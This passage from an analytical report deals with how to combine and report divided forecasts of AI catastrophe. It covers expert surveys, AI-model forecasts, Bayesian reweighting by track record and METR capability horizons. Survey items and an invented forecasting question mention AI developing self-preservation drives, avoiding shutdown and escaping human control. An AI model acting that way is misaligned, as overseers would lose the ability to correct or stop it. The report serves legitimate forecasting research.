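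The organisers then asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction caused by AI, whether by intention, accident or misuse. They also included the human population falling by half because of misaligned AI, and average well-being falling below 4 on a ten-point scale. The concerned group gave a median probability of 40% and the sceptics 30%. These medians were 0.4 apart in log-odds, compared with 5.3 for existential catastrophe by 2100.

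This question changed both the horizon and the outcomes, and both changes probably mattered. If the sceptics had spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100, which is about 19 times the risk they gave for an existential catastrophe in the same period. So unless they expect the danger to rise steeply later, the milder outcomes must account for much of their 30%. An organiser can separate the two effects by asking four questions, one for each combination of outcomes and horizon.

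The same 22 people can therefore look like two distant camps or one group, depending on the question. Many of the sceptics considered their own forecasts of extinction by 2100 worryingly high, even though they were low. One argued that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policies.

In their forecasts, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

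Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about that last difference. One suggested that it came from the positions the camps were defending, not from their tastes, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the record. Another accepted this but did not think it excused those predicting a break, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong and failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a warning sign. If the first reader is right, the camps might swap ways of arguing on a question where the historical record was against the sceptics. The institute lists such a test among its ideas for further research.

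### Tools and agents in Field's survey

Experts seem even more sharply split in public debate than in the collaboration. Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, begins with the views of two well-known researchers. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. But journalists tend to quote people with striking views, so a collection of quoted estimates will overrepresent both extremes.

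Field inferred two viewpoints, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent, from correlations between answers, but these correlations don't by themselves show that the respondents form two separate groups.

Field's survey also found evidence of overlap. 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both. The expectation that self-preservation drives will emerge, a defining belief of the "agent" view, hardly differed by occupation. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.71 among safety researchers, 3.35 among academics and 3.36 in industry. Safety researchers and academics differed more on whether people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, averaging 1.29 and 2.93 respectively.

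The sample can't support much more. Field emailed 1,090 people and 111 replied, and nobody knows whether the other 90% hold milder views. The published occupation percentages fit a total of 86 people (57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others), which suggests that 25 respondents did not state an occupation. The safety researchers' average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh (1.29 is 9/7 and 3.71 is 26/7), so they probably come from seven people. If one of the seven had answered 5 instead of 1, the group's average would have risen by 0.57.

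The best reading of the survey is that opinions form one broad range, with a handful of safety researchers near one end on some statements. The individual ratings could show otherwise if an analyst combined each person's answers into a single score from "tool" to "agent", plotted the scores and found two groups with few people between them.

### LEAP's experts in 2026

The most recent large panel to consider catastrophe is LEAP, which surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026. As in the 2022 tournament, an event counted as a catastrophe if it killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Respondents also made forecasts assuming that AI progress up to 2030 would match the slow or the rapid scenario described earlier. The table gives the median expert's forecast of a catastrophe caused by AI.

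| Assumption about AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the median risk forecasts as roughly five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 they are more than twelve times higher. Both ratios are much smaller than the one in the adversarial collaboration, where the forecasts were 0.12% and 20%. Even if half the panel were certain of slow progress and the other half certain of rapid progress, these medians would produce forecasts of 2% and 10% for 2100. The larger disagreement in the adversarial collaboration must also involve what people expect capable AI to do, or how well they expect society to respond.

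The forecasters' written reasons suggest that they disagreed about how society would respond. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt, but only some expected smaller disasters to bring protective rules into force before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

The survey had a separate question about such smaller disasters, which it defined as an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. In 2022 the superforecasters were far less worried than the experts about catastrophe and extinction, yet here they were slightly more pessimistic. If one person held the experts' median forecasts, they would see a 60% chance that the worst AI event by 2050 passes the lower threshold but falls short of the higher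 one. Their forecast of the damage would have a long tail, or perhaps a broad middle, but it would not be divided between safety and ruin. (The gap between 50 deaths and 800 million is enormous, and only questions with thresholds in between could show where in it the probability lies.)

The median expert's 5% for 2100 doesn't show how the panel divides. In a large panel split into two tight camps, the median would nearly always equal one camp's answer, so a median between the extremes suggests that at least some experts hold intermediate views. This is weak evidence, because a few people in the middle would be enough to produce such a median. The institute's highlights report medians for this question but no quartiles. Quartiles of, say, 2% and 10% would indicate that half the panel is close to the median, while quartiles of 0.2% and 25% would be consistent with either two camps or one very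 wide spread. Distinguishing between those two would require the individual answers, on a log-odds scale.

AI specialists in the 2022 tournament gave a median probability of 12% to a catastrophe by 2100. LEAP's experts, who include economists and policy specialists, gave a median of 5% using the same threshold for catastrophe. The mix of professions affects the median, so the lower figure does not show that experts have become less worried. Forecasts from people who took part in both studies would show whether their views have changed.

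LEAP also asked for the probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, which the median expert put at 10%. The institute calculated the share of this risk that each respondent attributed to AI and then took the median of those shares, which avoids the error of dividing one group median by another. The median share was about 30% under slow progress and 67% under rapid progress.

### Forecasts by AI models

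In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a public dashboard of forecasts by AI models, which it updates weekly. Each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The dashboard uses the four models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability, with at most one from each model family. At the launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The headline forecast is the unweighted median of the four models' forecasts.

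For a catastrophe caused by AI, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the models' median forecasts are 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The last two are more than double those of LEAP's experts, who answered a similar but not identical question. The models' forecasts also imply that the annual risk will rise quickly. At a constant 0.01% a year, the risk by the end of 2030 would be about 0.04%, less than a tenth of the 0.47% forecast.

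The four models' forecasts for 2050 range from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two forecasts must average 6%. Neither can be above 7.5%, so neither can be below 4.5%. Three of the models were therefore between 4.5% and 7.5%, and Opus 5 was well below them, but one forecast out of four is too few to count as a separate camp.

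The close agreement of the other three isn't strong evidence either. The models come from two companies, learned from much of the same text and can find the same published forecasts online, including LEAP's. If they are repeating a consensus, their agreement is no further evidence for it. Running each model many times, with and without access to other people's forecasts, would show how much of the agreement comes from copying and how much each model's answer varies between runs.

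The dashboard also includes forecasts that assume faster progress. Each model forecast the top score on the capabilities index six months ahead, then estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 if the score reached the 75th percentile of that forecast. This assumption raised the probability by a factor of 1.42, which would take the median from 0.47% to about 0.67%. The condition is much milder than LEAP's rapid scenario, so a smaller effect is expected.

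The dashboard's median may move without any news, because a new model can enter whenever it scores high enough. Anyone who follows the dashboard over time therefore needs to check which models are in it. Changes in each model's own forecasts are a better guide to the effect of news.

### Surveys with other thresholds

Some surveys report much higher numbers because they ask about different events. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of AI researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. These shares are too large for the worried researchers to be just a thin tail above a sceptical majority. But the 10% threshold is close to the middle of the sample, so it would split any spread of opinion into two large groups.

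The same survey contains better evidence of two peaks inside individual forecasts. Among the researchers who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes, so many of them apparently consider both extremes possible. Whether their forecasts dip between the extremes depends on how much probability they gave to moderate outcomes, so plotting each person's full set of answers would be more informative than reporting the share above any threshold.

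*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 272 international experts in late 2025, defined catastrophe by thresholds such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts judged that, if the world carried on as usual, 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. LEAP's median for a catastrophe by 2030 was 0.3%, but its threshold was far higher, at hundreds of millions of deaths.

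LEAP's question about smaller disasters is a closer match, because it has the same threshold for financial damage. Its experts gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and, if one occurred, a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031, which implies about a 16% chance by 2031. The forecasts for the 18 risks imply that the chance of at least one catastrophe is just over 10% if they would all strike together, and at least 85% if they are independent. The two panels may therefore roughly agree or differ greatly, and asking directly for the chance of at least one catastrophe would have shown which.

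The study ran in three rounds using the Delphi method, in which experts see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. Revision can correct misunderstandings, but it also draws answers towards the centre of the group. The first-round answers are therefore more useful than the last-round answers for finding a second peak.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This result measures support for a policy and can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe, because a researcher who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 25% may both want to slow down. The sceptic in the adversarial collaboration would also want them to slow down.

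## Using track records to weigh the two camps

An organiser who keeps both camps in the combined forecast still has to choose how much weight to give each. Headcounts are a poor basis because they depend on whom the organiser invited. Past accuracy is better, provided the camps gave different forecasts on questions that have since been resolved.

The organiser first fixes who belongs to each camp, then picks near-term questions on which the camps give different probabilities. If they give the same probability, the outcome can't favour either. When a question resolves, the organiser multiplies each camp's weight by the probability the camp gave to what happened, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

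new wᵢ = wᵢpᵢ / Σ wⱼpⱼ.

This is Bayes' rule, which treats each weight as the probability that the camp's model of the world is right. Suppose the first camp has a weight of 60% and the second 40%, and an event happens that the first camp gave a 10% chance and the second a 50% chance. Multiplying each camp's weight by its probability gives 0.06 and 0.20, so the second camp's weight rises to 0.20 / 0.26, or about 77%. If the event had not happened, the products would have been 0.54 and 0.20, and the second camp's weight would have fallen to 27%.

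The ratio between the two weights changes by a factor of 5, which is the ratio of the two probabilities. The logarithm of this factor is the difference between the camps' logarithmic scores, so an organiser can add up each camp's scores over many questions and use the difference between the totals to update the weights. Brier scores can't be used this way. If one camp gave 1% to something that happened and the other gave 0.1%, their Brier scores would be nearly equal (0.980 and 0.998), but Bayes' rule would raise the first camp's weight from 40% to 87%.

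### The results of the 2022 tournament

The largest set of resolved forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Forecasting Research Institute, September 2025) covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of them concerned AI's results on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

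| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. An organiser who treated the groups as two camps might, for example, start with 60% of the weight on the superforecasters and 40% on the experts. If the four results were independent, the organiser could multiply their likelihood ratios, which gives 65 to 1 in the experts' favour and would raise the experts' weight to 98%.

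But all four results depended on how fast language models improved. If both groups thought the four were as likely to arrive together as their separate probabilities allow, each group's chance of seeing all four is its lowest single probability, which is 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the other group. The ratio is then 3.7, and the experts' weight rises only to 71%. The same four results can support anything from a moderate shift to near certainty, depending on a correlation that nobody asked about. An organiser can learn about this correlation by also asking for the probability that all the results in a set occur.

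The experts' advantage disappears over the full set of questions. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a statistically insignificant gap. On climate technology, the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

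The climate specialists' mistakes are little evidence against the AI specialists' model of AI, so it is reasonable to weigh the AI camps on AI questions alone. But the organiser has to decide this before the outcomes are known. Someone who picks the four AI questions afterwards, because they were surprising, will give the experts too much credit.

Simple rules belong in the comparison as well. The participants' median forecast was better than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat a rule that extended the current trend. If neither camp can beat a trend line, the comparison tells the organiser more about how well the trend line forecasts than about which camp to favour.

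The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on these questions and forecasts of long-term risk. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the test could have missed a weak one. The accuracy scores also combined questions about AI with questions about bioweapons and carbon capture, so someone who understood AI unusually well might not stand out. Using only the AI questions would fix that, but four closely related questions are too few to rank people reliably.

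### AI and the Millennium Prize Problems

A question from LEAP seems to offer a cleaner test. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven mathematical problems, one already solved, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert forecasts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, the top quarter of experts gave at least 50% and the bottom quarter at most 10%. For 2040, the top tenth gave at least 95% and the bottom tenth at most 10%.

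AI then produced such proofs much sooner than most of the panel expected. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge had found with the company's AI, Claude. With the top and bottom quarters at 50% and 10%, the worked example above would seem to apply directly, which would raise the optimists' weight from 40% to 77%.

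The resolution rules make it harder to use track records to weigh the two camps. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland, who also works on LEAP, explains that a Millennium Prize Problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute declares it solved. Five mathematicians from the relevant field would then have to agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* require a solution to be published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years to pass after publication, and mathematicians to generally accept the solution before the institute will consider it.

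A proof from late 2026 therefore cannot count by the end of 2027. It could count by the end of 2030 if a qualifying outlet publishes it by the end of 2028, but Clay may take longer than the minimum. For the Poincaré conjecture, the only one of the problems solved earlier, more than seven years passed between publication and the prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), issued on 4 December, calls the Riemann announcement a moment of enormous historic significance, but says the proof will probably be arduous for people to understand and defends the "unhurried" process.

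The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported that OpenAI would not claim the prize, and that the fluid in the proof breaks down under an outside force, which might not fit Clay's formulation. The Riemann proof doesn't have this problem, so the 2030 question could resolve "yes" even if Clay rejected the Navier–Stokes proof.

The 2027 question will almost certainly resolve "no". If it does, the median expert's 10% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.01, and Mayland's 2% forecast will have a score of 0.0004. The 2030 question is still open, so the table gives both possible scores.

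| Forecast for 2030 | Brier score if "yes" | Brier score if "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (lower edge of the top quarter) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 40% (Mayland) | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 20% (median expert) | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 10% (upper edge of the bottom quarter) | 0.81 | 0.01 |

Scoring the forecasts as if the question had been about the proofs themselves would penalise experts who followed the rules. It would also change the score for the median expert's 10% by 2027 from 0.01 to 0.81. Under the rules, a "yes" in 2027 needed a solution published by the end of 2025, a few months after the survey. Mayland put 2027 close to zero because of this two-year wait, but gave 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. The median of 10% suggests that many experts either missed the wait or answered a looser question.

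Two people can also give the same forecast for 2030 for opposite reasons. Suppose one thinks there is a 10% chance that AI produces a proof, and that Clay would certainly accept it in time. The other thinks there is a 50% chance of a proof, and a 20% chance that Clay would accept it in time. Both enter 10%. Now that the proofs exist, the second person's weight relative to the first's should rise fivefold under Bayes' rule, but we can't calculate that update from their forecasts alone.

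LEAP collected more than 600,000 words of written reasons in its first three surveys, and these help explain the low forecasts. Some low forecasters argued that the problems need conceptual breakthroughs beyond the current kind of AI, while others relied on Clay's two-year rule. The proofs are strong evidence against the first argument but no evidence against the second. An organiser could sort the low forecasts by reason and move weight away from the first group now, without waiting for Clay's decision. In a future survey, it would be simpler to ask two questions, one about the proof and one about its recognition.

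### Time horizons in 2026

METR's time horizons measure AI progress more often than prizes do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Researchers time human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fit a curve relating an AI model's success rate to how long a task takes a person. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

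LEAP surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The longest 80% horizon at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

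Forecasters who follow the field closely also underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026, when the record 50% horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20% and 80% quantiles of about 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

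METR published its latest update on 20 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the figure is a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline measure, it is around 40 hours. That would put it at Cotra's 80% quantile with six weeks of the year left. A calibrated forecaster should see an outcome that high one time in five.

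LEAP's forecasts concern the 80% horizon, so the working week can't be compared with them directly, but METR has found that the two horizons follow very similar trends. If the 80% horizon also doubled every 3.6 months from its level on 8 May, it passed eight hours in early October and reached about 11 hours by 20 November, three times the experts' forecast for the end of the year. The median expert had given it an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. These 80% horizon figures are extrapolations. METR has also since added longer tasks to its set, so organisers who ask about such a measure should state which version they will use to resolve the question.

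Superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did in 2022, but in 2026 they expected the eight-hour milestone sooner than experts did. A forecaster's profession therefore doesn't reliably show which camp they belong to. If the organiser had moved weight from superforecasters to experts because of the Olympiad, the 2026 forecasts of the eight-hour milestone would have been worse.

#### When the measurement is uncertain

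An organiser who scores a horizon forecast as if METR's figure were exact will overstate what they have learned. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in its full title.

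Measurement error reduces how much a result should shift weight between the camps. In a hypothetical example, the slow camp expects a horizon of 20 hours and the fast camp expects 40, each with a bell curve on a scale of doublings and a standard deviation of half a doubling. If METR measured exactly 40 hours without error, the fast camp's forecast would have given that result 7.4 times the probability density that the slow camp's did, and the fast camp's weight would rise from 40% to 83%. An interval like the one for Opus 4.6 corresponds to a measurement error of about 0.93 doublings. Adding that error's variance to each camp's own reduces the ratio to about 1.6, and the fast camp's weight rises only to 51%.

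#### When both camps are surprised

Reweighting compares the camps only with each other. If both gave a result little chance, one still gains weight, even though both predicted badly. Both camps may have given little chance to the recent progress in coding. The AI Futures Project, known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, wrote in 2026 that AI agents had improved at coding faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. Its forecasters shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

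One remedy is to reserve some weight for "neither", an unspecified third model. Suppose the slow camp has a weight of 54%, the fast camp 36% and "neither" 10%. A result then arrives to which the slow camp gave a probability of 2% and the fast camp 8%, while the organiser had assigned it 50% under "neither". The new weights are 12%, 32% and 56%. They depend on the arbitrary 50%, but a large rise in "neither" is a useful warning to look for a camp missing from the panel.

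The way long-range forecasts are revised can also give reason to distrust them before any outcome is known. A coherent forecaster can't expect to revise in a particular direction, because the forecast should already include that expectation. Sarma and colleagues note that forecast dates for AGI have moved earlier in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the Expert Survey, the median date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. These shifts are a reason to distrust the slow end of the older forecasts, although different people answered each round and the mistakes are not independent, since all the methods respond to the same news. Sarma and colleagues also warn that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration.

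### From speed to danger

All these results concern how fast AI improves. Organisers often want to weigh camps that disagree about catastrophe, and these may not be the same camps that disagree about the speed of progress. In the adversarial collaboration, for example, sceptics and worried participants gave almost the same probability that AI would outperform people in nearly every field by 2100.

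The invented panel on extinction can show how much this matters. Sceptics, who put the risk at 0.1%, have 60% of the weight, and worried people, who put it at 30%, have the other 40%. Suppose 60% of the worried camp and 50% of the sceptics expect fast progress. An event then occurs to which everyone who expects fast progress had given a 50% chance, and everyone else 10%.

| Group | Weight before | Weight after |
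|---|---|---|
| Worried, expects fast progress | 24% | 38% |
| Worried, expects slow progress | 16% | 5% |
| Sceptical, expects fast progress | 30% | 47% |
| Sceptical, expects slow progress | 30% | 9% |

The weight on fast progress rises from 54% to 85%, but the weight on the worried camp rises only from 40% to 43%, and the panel's average probability of extinction goes from 12% to 13%. If every worried person had expected fast progress and every sceptic slow progress, the same event would have raised the weight on the worried camp to 77% and the average to 23%. The organiser can measure how much the split over speed overlaps with the split over risk by asking everyone about both.

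This calculation leaves each person's risk estimate unchanged. Faster progress may raise the danger by leaving less time to prepare, and LEAP's experts gave higher risk estimates when told to assume faster progress. People who hold that view should raise their forecasts, and the organiser can collect the revised numbers. Revising forecasts is a separate step from moving weight between camps, and mixing the two can count the same evidence twice.

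Some accounts of the future link fast progress to danger more closely. The AI Digest's yearly survey asks for forecasts of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* presents the survey as a way to track something like an "AI 2027 worldview", in which AI takes over AI research, capabilities surge and a range of risks follows. Fast progress supports the earlier steps of that account but does little to test the last one, since a sceptic may accept the surge and still expect people to keep control.

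Questions about control, accidents and society's response separate the risk camps better. In the earlier invented example of a crux, the worried forecaster gave an 80% chance that METR would find dangerous abilities such as avoiding shutdown, and the sceptic gave 20%. If METR found them, the worried camp's weight would rise from 40% to 73%, and otherwise it would fall to 14%. A panel that wants to use its track record to weigh forecasts of catastrophe needs several questions like this, with different causes and dates.

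### What the accuracy of AI forecasters adds

Organisers can now get near-term forecasts from AI as well as people. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as those in the Metaculus Cup. Most are specialised systems built by start-ups, and general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so AI forecasters make it practical to compare the camps' forecasts with a strong outside forecast on hundreds of questions. Repeatedly beating that outside forecast on questions about AI is better evidence of a camp's forecasting skill than only beating the other camp.

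Parity with superforecasters is less impressive where superforecasters do badly, and AI progress is such a subject. Alexander writes that the top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. If the proofs count, that forecast earns a Brier score of 0.90, and a camp that had said 50% would gain weight relative to it by a factor of ten. (Some of the experts Alexander mentions don't think AI is a special problem for forecasters.)

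Long-range forecasts also rely on conditional judgements, such as the chance of a catastrophe if AI takes over AI research. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers there expected gradual improvement and thought the models were still behind top superforecasters. This weakness also limits the value of having an AI forecaster assume one camp's model and fill in the near-term probabilities that the camp never gave, since those would be conditional forecasts too. A good record over a few months gives little reason to trust the AI models on the AIRO dashboard when they forecast catastrophe by 2100, because nobody has checked any of their forecasts over such a long period.

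Causal questions are even harder. If safety rules tend to follow accidents, a forecaster may correctly predict more accidents in countries with strict rules, even though the rules prevent accidents. To test whether AI forecasters can tell causation from correlation, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on many times. They can then compare the forecasts with the whole distribution of outcomes, which we can never observe for real events. Researchers could also use the game to test two-peaked forecasts, by picking positions from which the replays end in two separate clusters and checking whether the AI forecasts have two peaks with a valley between them.

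## Reporting a two-peaked forecast to people who must decide

Someone who has to set a budget or draft a law will rarely study a pooled distribution. They will remember a sentence or two, so the organiser has to choose those sentences carefully. Suppose the invented growth forecast comes from the divided panel, where sixty people expect only the slow world and forty only the fast one. A report could present it in this order:

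1. The panel gives a 60% chance that AI remains one useful technology among many, and a 40% chance that it takes over most work.
2. In the first case, growth has an 80% chance of being between 1.2% and 3.8%. In the second, the same range is 11.2% to 18.8%. Growth between 5% and 9% has a chance of about 1%.
3. A chart shows every panellist's central forecast as a dot.
4. Nobody on the panel expects both worlds to be possible. Disagreement between panellists accounts for 90% of the variance, and their own uncertainty for 10%.
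5. The mean of the linear pool is 7.5% and its median is 3.5%.

The single number comes last because a reader who sees 7.5% first will probably take everything after it as a margin of error around 7.5%. If each of the hundred panellists had given a two-peaked forecast, only the third and fourth items would change. That change would matter because a minister can question two camps about their reasons, but has to look for new evidence when all the panellists are undecided in the same way.

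The weights in the first item depend on where the organiser draws the line between the peaks. Here, any line between 5% and 9% gives the same weights to within about one percentage point. If moving the line within the valley changed the weights by ten points, the valley would be too shallow to justify reporting two separate scenarios.

Charts of the pooled curve need each peak's probability printed above it as a percentage, because many readers judge by height, and the slow peak's height exaggerates its share. Murphy and colleagues also scale LEAP's pooled curves to the same maximum height, so readers can compare the curves' shapes across years but not their heights.

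In a repeated survey, the organiser should also report how many people changed their forecasts, because large changes in opposite directions can nearly cancel out in the average. When LEAP repeated its question about AI's impact by 2040, the experts' average level rose only slightly, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports that 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one.

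### Ranges that readers confuse

LEAP publishes three ranges for many of its forecasts, usually in footnotes to a single headline number. Each runs from a 25th to a 75th percentile, so readers can easily mistake one for another. The table gives all three for LEAP's forecast of the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, which has a median of 18%. It also gives them for two versions of the invented panel.

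| Range | LEAP, work hours | Invented panel, two camps | Invented panel, everyone holds both peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle half of the pooled distribution | 7.3–34.6% | 2.3–14.0% | 2.3–14.0% |
| Middle half of the panellists' medians | 9–30% | 2.5–15.0% | 3.5% only |
| Median 25% quantile to median 75% quantile | 9–28% | 1.8–3.2% | 2.3–14.0% |

The first range combines both sources of spread. The second shows only how far people's central forecasts differ, and the third shows roughly how uncertain a typical panellist is. The last two are almost the same on LEAP's question, so a reader may treat them as two estimates of one thing. They are very different in the invented panel. The third range omits the fast world altogether when the panel is split into two camps, and if all the panellists share the same belief, the second shrinks to a point. Murphy and colleagues warn that 9–28% is not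 a typical confidence interval.

The shaded bands in LEAP's charts show percentiles of the experts' medians and, according to the caption, are not confidence intervals. The bands leave out each expert's own uncertainty, so a band can be narrow because the experts gave similar medians, even if each of them is unsure.

A bootstrap band is even easier to misread. An analyst makes one by drawing a new sample of the same size from the respondents, allowing repeats, and recalculating the average. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form the band. It measures how precisely the survey estimates the average, so it narrows as the sample grows. For the divided panel of 100, the band around the mean forecast runs from about 6.3% to 8.7% growth, and no panellist's central forecast falls inside it. With 10,000 panellists, it would run from 7.4% to 7.6%, even though the camps would be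 just as far apart.

Earlier charts of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI showed such a band, along with a few dozen randomly chosen individual forecasts. Adamczewski replaces the band with the middle half of the individual curves, because a band holding 95% of them would cover almost the whole chart. This is a clear improvement, though the middle half can still leave out a camp with fewer than a quarter of the panel.

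Adamczewski also recommends giving two points on the curve instead of the median year. In the suggested wording, the median expert thinks there is a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Adamczewski admits that "the median expert thinks" is a simplification, since nobody answered a question about those two years. The wording also includes the range of probabilities that the middle half of the experts gave for each date, which is 25% to 100% for 2103. For readers with very little time, the shortest version is that full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103.

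Two quantiles summarise a one-peaked forecast well but can mislead readers about a two-peaked one. The invented growth forecast has a 20% quantile of 2.1% and an 80% quantile of 15.0%, so it could be shortened to "growth will most likely be between 2.1% and 15%". That is true, but it draws attention to the middle of the range, where there is almost no probability. "A 60% chance of growth around 2.5% and a 40% chance of growth around 15%" describes both peaks in only a few more words. Adamczewski is probably right that one headline result will spread whatever the organiser does, so it is best to write a headline that includes both peaks.

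### Choosing the single number by the cost of errors

A decision-maker may still need one number to put into a plan. The best choice depends on how the cost of a mistake grows with its size. If the cost is the square of the error, the expected cost of planning for growth of a is

E[(X − a)²] = Var(X) + (a − mean)²,

which is lowest when a is the mean. If the cost is proportional to the size of the error, the median is best. The table compares four plans for the invented forecast, and its last column covers a plan that works only if growth is within 2 points of the planned rate.

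| Planned growth | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Chance that growth is within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (highest peak) | 66.7 | 5.5 | 57% |
| 3.5% (median) | 57.7 | 5.3 | 50% |
| 7.5% (mean) | 41.7 | 6.0 | 1.4% |
| 15% (second peak) | 98.0 | 8.5 | 20% |

Suppose an electricity company has to fix its capacity now, can cover small errors cheaply, and would be ruined by large ones. It is reasonable to approximate its cost as proportional to the square of the error, so the company should plan for 7.5% growth, even though the forecaster thinks growth near that figure is very unlikely. The plan will be about 5 points too high in the slow world or 7.5 points too low in the fast one. Either error would cost much less than the 12.5-point error the company would risk by planning for one of the two peaks.

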